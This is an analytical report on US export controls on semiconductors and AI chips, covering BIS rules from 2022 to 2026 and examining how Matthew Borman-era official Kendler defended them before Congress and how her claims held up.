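Some exporters wanted concessions from Washington. One commenter on the 2022 rule proposed that if allies would not adopt similar controls, BIS should temporarily let American companies make civilian sales that foreign rivals could easily make instead. BIS promised only to keep its foreign direct product rules under review.

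### The rules of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, seven weeks before the Biden administration ended, BIS released its last big package of chipmaking controls, which CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* called "a bombshell". The package added 140 entities to the Entity List and controlled 24 more types of equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

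The package also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips mounted beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. BIS set the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of memory, low enough to cover every type then in production. Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. tightens curbs on China’s access to AI memory, chip tools*, expected the curbs to affect SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. A Chinese company that designed its own AI processor would now also need another source of fast memory. The control did little to restrict the H20, because memory already packaged with a processor was subject to the processor's rules.

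The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote two new foreign direct product rules for equipment, described in its *Advanced Computing SME Rule*. One covered foreign-made goods going to 16 listed entities, and the other covered certain foreign-made chipmaking tools going to China and other embargoed countries. BIS also introduced a concept it called "contains", under which a single chip inside a foreign tool could bring the tool under American jurisdiction if the chip was made using American technology. Almost any modern tool could meet that condition.

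BIS exempted equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) described the exemption as an exchange in which Japan and the Netherlands were expected to announce related controls of their own. The Netherlands did so in January 2025. The arrangement was formally cooperative, but the allies negotiated knowing that Washington could claim jurisdiction over their companies' machines.

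They, or at least American industry, also won some limits. Hawkins reported that the package stopped short of earlier proposals to sanction more of China's leading companies. China retaliated the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Kendler again gave military-civil fusion as the reason. She described the longstanding goal as "constraining the PRC's ability to indigenize the most advanced technologies" without unduly interfering with trade. She was franker here about the industrial side of the policy than in 2022, when she said the controls did not rest on economic considerations.

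### What the Trump administration kept and changed

In January 2025, days before Kendler left, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licensing and controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. American companies and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

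In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed, the two properties that the 2023 test ignored. But by July it had assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the sales revenue. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same processing score, 15,832. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and met a limit on memory speed. It also required testing in the United States and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

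These decisions left the 2023 definitions in place, so an H200 still needed a licence for China, but an exporter could now hope to get one. This was a larger retreat from Kendler's policy than the withdrawal of the diffusion rule, which had hardly begun to operate. The Biden administration had refused to let Nvidia keep selling China the A800, and the H200 scores about three times as high on the rules' measure of performance.

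The administration went further than Kendler's office had in restricting remote access to chips. BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of that gap.

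The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, added up across all the chips, or about 760 H100s or 2,400 A100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites.

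Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The firm also says BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences for advanced chips, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. None of the five was on the October 2023 list. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged the five countries to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

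The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The White House also led the policy in 2022, but Kendler's office drafted the rules then, and the Treasury was the department most reluctant to act.

The 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one important part, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS also restored the licence requirements for the country groups it had chosen in October 2023.

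Much of the design from Kendler's years survives. BIS still classifies AI chips by the 2023 entry in its control list, measures computing power by total processing performance and considers where a buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. High-bandwidth memory still has its own place in the control list, and none of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists from November 2026 loosens the equipment controls. The main change is to the near-certain refusal of powerful data-centre chips for China, which the January 2026 policy ended for chips as strong as the H200.

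## How did Kendler defend the rules before Congress, and how have the claims held up?

Between May 2023 and July 2024, Kendler testified at four congressional hearings on export controls. She appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 31 May 2023 and 25 July 2024, and before subcommittees of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 12 December 2023 and 17 January 2024. Her prepared statements reuse whole passages, so readers can easily see which claims she repeated and which she dropped.

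Few members objected to the aim of the rules. At the first hearing, Democrats and Republicans agreed that China was a major threat, according to *Countering China* (2023), a summary by the financial industry group SIFMA. Most critics thought BIS approved too many exports, while a few worried about the cost to American companies.

### Was licensing strict?

In May 2023 Kendler cited the bureau's licensing figures as evidence of "close scrutiny". She updated them in July 2024 in a statement printed with the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026).

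| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications reviewed for China | 5,064 | 4,494 |
| Denied or returned without action | about 26% | about 30% |
| Average processing time, China | about 90 days | about 92 days |
| Average processing time, other countries | 43 days | about 31 days |

Kendler argued that these figures understate how strict the system was, because companies generally don't waste time on applications they expect to fail. Applications for China fell 26.2 percent between 2021 and 2022.

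That is a fair point about approval rates, but it also means that a 26 percent refusal rate can't show that BIS was strict, because the rate depends on what companies choose to submit. Kendler also combined denials with returned applications, some of which BIS returns because they are incomplete or the export needs no licence. The chip rule was in force for only the last 12 weeks of 2022, so that year's figures are weak evidence of its effects.

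Five days before the December hearing, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a 61-page report attacking BIS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023). In it the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that BIS put business ahead of security. The committee cited these figures:

- In 2021 BIS approved nearly 90 percent of applications to send China goods on its control list.
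- Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved licences worth $60 billion for exports to Huawei and $40 billion for exports to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.
- In the first three months of 2022 it approved more than $23 billion in licences for Chinese companies on the Entity List and denied only 8 percent of the applications.

Only the last of these falls within Kendler's time in office, and her point about self-selection partly answers it. For many listed companies, BIS presumed denial for some goods and reviewed others case by case, and exporters mostly applied for licenses for the goods reviewed case by case. But the committee objected to BIS reviewing so many goods that way. It wanted a presumption of denial for everything sent to a listed company, and it wanted the regulations to define "presumption of denial", which they did not.

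The committee also wanted BIS to refuse all exports to China of goods controlled for national security reasons. It calculated that licensed exports of controlled goods were worth $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1 percent of US exports to China, so refusing them all would hardly affect trade.

Kendler's own argument about military-civil fusion gave the House committee some support, because it was hard to see, given that argument, how officials could be confident about the roughly 70 percent of applications they approved. She answered that officials assessed the risk of diversion in each case, using intelligence as well as public sources. Outsiders can't check those judgments, and the committee didn't trust them.

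Part of the dispute was about the power of the BIS official who chairs the Operating Committee. The chair can usually overrule the other departments, and went against the majority in 23 of 380 cases in the 2019 fiscal year. The House committee wanted decisions made by majority vote instead. It also thought the five-day deadline for appeals gave the other departments too little time to prepare a complicated case.

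There were very few of these cases, and they also predated Kendler's tenure. But disagreements became more common while she was in office. Between 2019 and 2023, the Operating Committee's caseload rose from 380 to 614, and the number of cases that went on to Kendler's committee rose from 18 to 45.

The House committee also complained that BIS often listed one part of a Chinese company and left its affiliates free to buy. SenseTime, a surveillance company, told investors that its listing had caused no material harm. The committee proposed extending each listing to any subsidiary of which the listed company owned at least half. BIS adopted such a rule in September 2025, then suspended it for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China.

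Licensing also does not stop sellers who never apply for a license. At the July 2024 hearing, Senator John Kennedy cited a Wall Street Journal article that identified 70 distributors offering restricted Nvidia chips in China, and an estimate that 12,500 chips had reached the country. Kendler said she could not speak to the report and referred him to the bureau's enforcement branch, which she did not run. When Kennedy asked whether she talked to her enforcement team, she said yes.

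Kendler had a better answer in her prepared statement. BIS had only 150 enforcement agents, its licensing software dated from 2006, and its budget had stayed at $191 million for two years. The bureau was handling more than 42,000 license applications a year, up from just under 26,000 in 2013. Kennedy said it needed people who talked to each other, not more money. The smuggling problem turned out to be large. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank whose estimate Kennedy had quoted, later estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

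### Were the controls already working?

In May 2023 Kendler told senators that the rules were "already" having an impact, and gave two examples. SMIC had removed its 14-nanometre process from the services listed on its website. SMEE, China's only maker of lithography machines, had made no major advance beyond equipment for 90-nanometre chips, a much older generation. She attributed this partly to SMEE's difficulty in getting foreign components and servicing, which had grown after BIS listed the company in December 2022.

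The website was weak evidence even then, because a company under sanctions has good reason not to advertise what it can do. In July 2022, three months before the chip rule, the analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making a simple 7-nanometre chip for mining cryptocurrency, well beyond the rule's 14-nanometre limit.

In late August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC had made its advanced processor with a 7-nanometre process. In September, Commerce Secretary Raimondo told a House committee that the government had no evidence China could make such chips at scale.

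Yet in December 2023 Kendler gave the House subcommittee the same two examples in the same words, and her statement did not mention the phone. The omission was serious because the passage about SMIC's website suggested that the company had retreated from 14-nanometre production, three months after it became publicly known that SMIC was making 7-nanometre phone chips in volume. Kendler could have made Raimondo's argument about scale, which was much stronger. By July 2024 she had dropped both examples from her prepared statement.

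Eliot Kang, the State Department official who testified beside Kendler in January 2024, was more open about the problem. He mentioned "advanced semiconductor chips popping up in Chinese companies" even after the controls, and suggested that delay and existing stocks were part of the explanation. That was plausible, since SMIC made the chips with foreign equipment, much of it bought before the rules.

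Kendler's December statement gave better evidence on Russia than on China. For Russia she cited trade figures, including a fall of about 56 percent in worldwide exports of the controlled microelectronics. Her evidence on China was only the two companies and the fact that Beijing was "surging resources" into its chip industry. That spending might show that the controls hurt, but critics had also warned that the controls would provoke it.

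The claim about SMEE has held up better. Chinese factories still depended on foreign lithography machines for their advanced chips in 2025. That December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, the most advanced type, but that it had not yet produced a working chip. Kendler's rules explain only part of this dependence. SMEE had made little progress for years before 2022, and the Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration.

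Chinese output of AI chips has been limited too. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. By comparison, analysts estimate that Nvidia sold China about a million H20s in 2024. CSIS, citing government officials, reported in 2025 that Huawei had also used intermediaries to obtain more than two million Ascend processor dies made by Taiwan's TSMC, despite the controls. According to Bloomberg, Huawei planned to increase production of its leading Ascend chip considerably in 2026, to about 600,000.

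China could make advanced chips, but not nearly enough of them, probably in large part because of the restrictions on equipment, including those the allies adopted. This is the best evidence for Kendler's claim, though none of it was available when she first made it.

The effect on AI models is much less clear. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close to the best American ones. It had trained the underlying model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to export to China until October 2023. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still behind the best American ones, but only by months.

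Chinese developers say that limited access to chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years, citing the Americans' greater computing power. Without the rules, the gap might well be smaller, or might not exist.

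But Chinese companies have compensated by making their training more efficient, renting chips abroad, buying smuggled ones and training on the outputs of American models. So far the American lead in models has not grown as the policy's White House planners expected, although the shortage of chips also limits how many people and companies China's models can serve.

### How sharp was the "scalpel"?

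Kendler told Congress that BIS used "a scalpel approach" to China, restricting key technologies while trying not to weaken American technological leadership or interfere unduly with harmless trade.

At the January 2024 hearing, transcribed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific* (2024), Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, warned Kendler that refusing an export also carries security risks. When BIS refuses one, he said, a company in another country makes the sale and builds up its own capacity. Kendler had presented the 90-day wait as proof of care, but Sherman argued that a long wait also does harm. If BIS takes so long that the customer goes elsewhere and then approves the sale, he said, the United States has "lost on all fronts".

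His time ran out before she could reply, but her written statement for that day already conceded much of the argument. Kendler wrote that the United States could not hinder its own exports "only to create a market opportunity" for foreign firms, and that the technologies it dominated enough to control alone were "few and far between". She acknowledged that the chip controls were not yet multilateral, but argued that the foreign direct product rule reached advanced chips made abroad anyway.

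This was a good answer for the most powerful AI chips but a weaker one for ordinary parts and materials. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, said that Silfex, a company in his district, supplied silicon wafers, which he called "more of a commodity". He said it could lose many jobs because it could no longer export them. Kendler replied that the controls focused on advanced technologies, declined to discuss a particular company and offered to follow up.

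Davidson did not explain which rule had affected Silfex, but the 2022 rule's factory controls could block even a low-technology export because of its destination. The controls targeted specific factories but covered almost everything an American company could sell them.

In July 2024, Senators Tim Scott and Katie Britt cited a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which Scott said had found $130 billion in financial losses across the industry. That figure is the fall in the affected suppliers' stock market value, so it reflects what investors expected when the government announced controls, not money the companies had already lost. The study also found lower revenue and profitability.

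In 2024, Britt asked how BIS balanced security against such costs. Kendler called it "a question that we struggle with every day" and said that controls by one country could lead foreign companies to "design out" American components. Her 2021 answer to Senator Toomey had not addressed a very similar danger.

The chip industry later made the argument more forcefully. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls "a failure". He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years and that the restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

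Huang had an interest in selling more chips, but Nvidia did lose market share, and Huawei gained from it. It is less clear that a looser policy would have kept China dependent on Nvidia. The House committee traced China's drive for technological independence to a 2006 strategy. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. The controls probably sped up a change that Beijing already wanted, but they also denied Chinese chipmakers some of the equipment they needed to complete it.

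### "No big gaps"

In January 2024, Kendler told Representative Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, "I think that we have room to improve, but there are no big gaps." The remark sounds much worse out of context. Wagner had asked which technologies Indo-Pacific countries were most worried about, how well they could protect them, and where the biggest gaps were. Kendler began by describing the White House's list of 19 critical technologies, and made the remark after Wagner interrupted to ask again about the gaps.

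She then explained that "we have controls in each of these spaces" and that most of them set a minimum level of performance, so they also cover later, more powerful products. She was saying that American controls existed in every category on the list, not that nobody could evade the chip rules. Her explanation did not answer Wagner's question about other countries.

Kang answered that question later in the hearing, saying that some countries in the region lacked basic laws on trade in sensitive goods, and that many were less willing to cooperate because China was their largest trading partner. He had also described "a glaring gap" in American policy, because controls on goods would not stop investors from passing know-how to Chinese companies.

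Kendler's answer was too confident even in the narrower sense she meant, because BIS already knew that Chinese companies could rent American chips through the cloud. In July 2024 she told senators that wider legal powers over remote access to data centres would help.

### The forensic institute

Much of the December and January hearings concerned the removal of China's Institute of Forensic Science from the Entity List, a decision unrelated to chips. BIS had listed the institute, part of the Ministry of Public Security, in 2020 over abuses of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. The administration removed it in November 2023, around the time President Biden met President Xi in California, in return for Chinese help against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year.

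Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired the December hearing, doubted that China would keep its side of the deal. He also said there was mounting evidence that BIS was "not really blocking" anything, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *China’s Offer To Fight Fentanyl Market Dubious, House Foreign Affairs Chair Says*. He told Kendler, "Don't try to bullshit a bullshitter," as WTTL's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders* reported.

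In January Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether the State Department had ordered the removal. Kendler replied that each of the four departments had an equal vote. Removal requires all four to agree, so Commerce could have blocked it, but Kendler did not suggest it had wanted to. When Barr compared the institute's genetic testing to the crimes of Nazi Germany, she said she was the granddaughter of a survivor and that human rights and preventing fentanyl deaths both mattered deeply to the administration. She said "we were comfortable taking the step" because the listing had hindered China's cooperation on drugs.

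Kendler did not claim that the institute had changed its conduct. "Sometimes, we make tradeoffs to protect our national security," she told Barr. This is hard to reconcile with her statement at the same hearing that BIS adds organisations to the Entity List on the basis of "specific and articulable facts" about what they do. The institute could be removed from the list without any change in those facts, because the government wanted something else from China more.

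Barr asked what the United States had received in return, and she left the details to Kang, who said he understood that China had stepped up enforcement and issued new rules on the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Young Kim, the subcommittee's chair, said that police in her California district were seeing more of the drug. Two months was too short to judge the deal. In September 2024 China imposed controls on three more of those chemicals.
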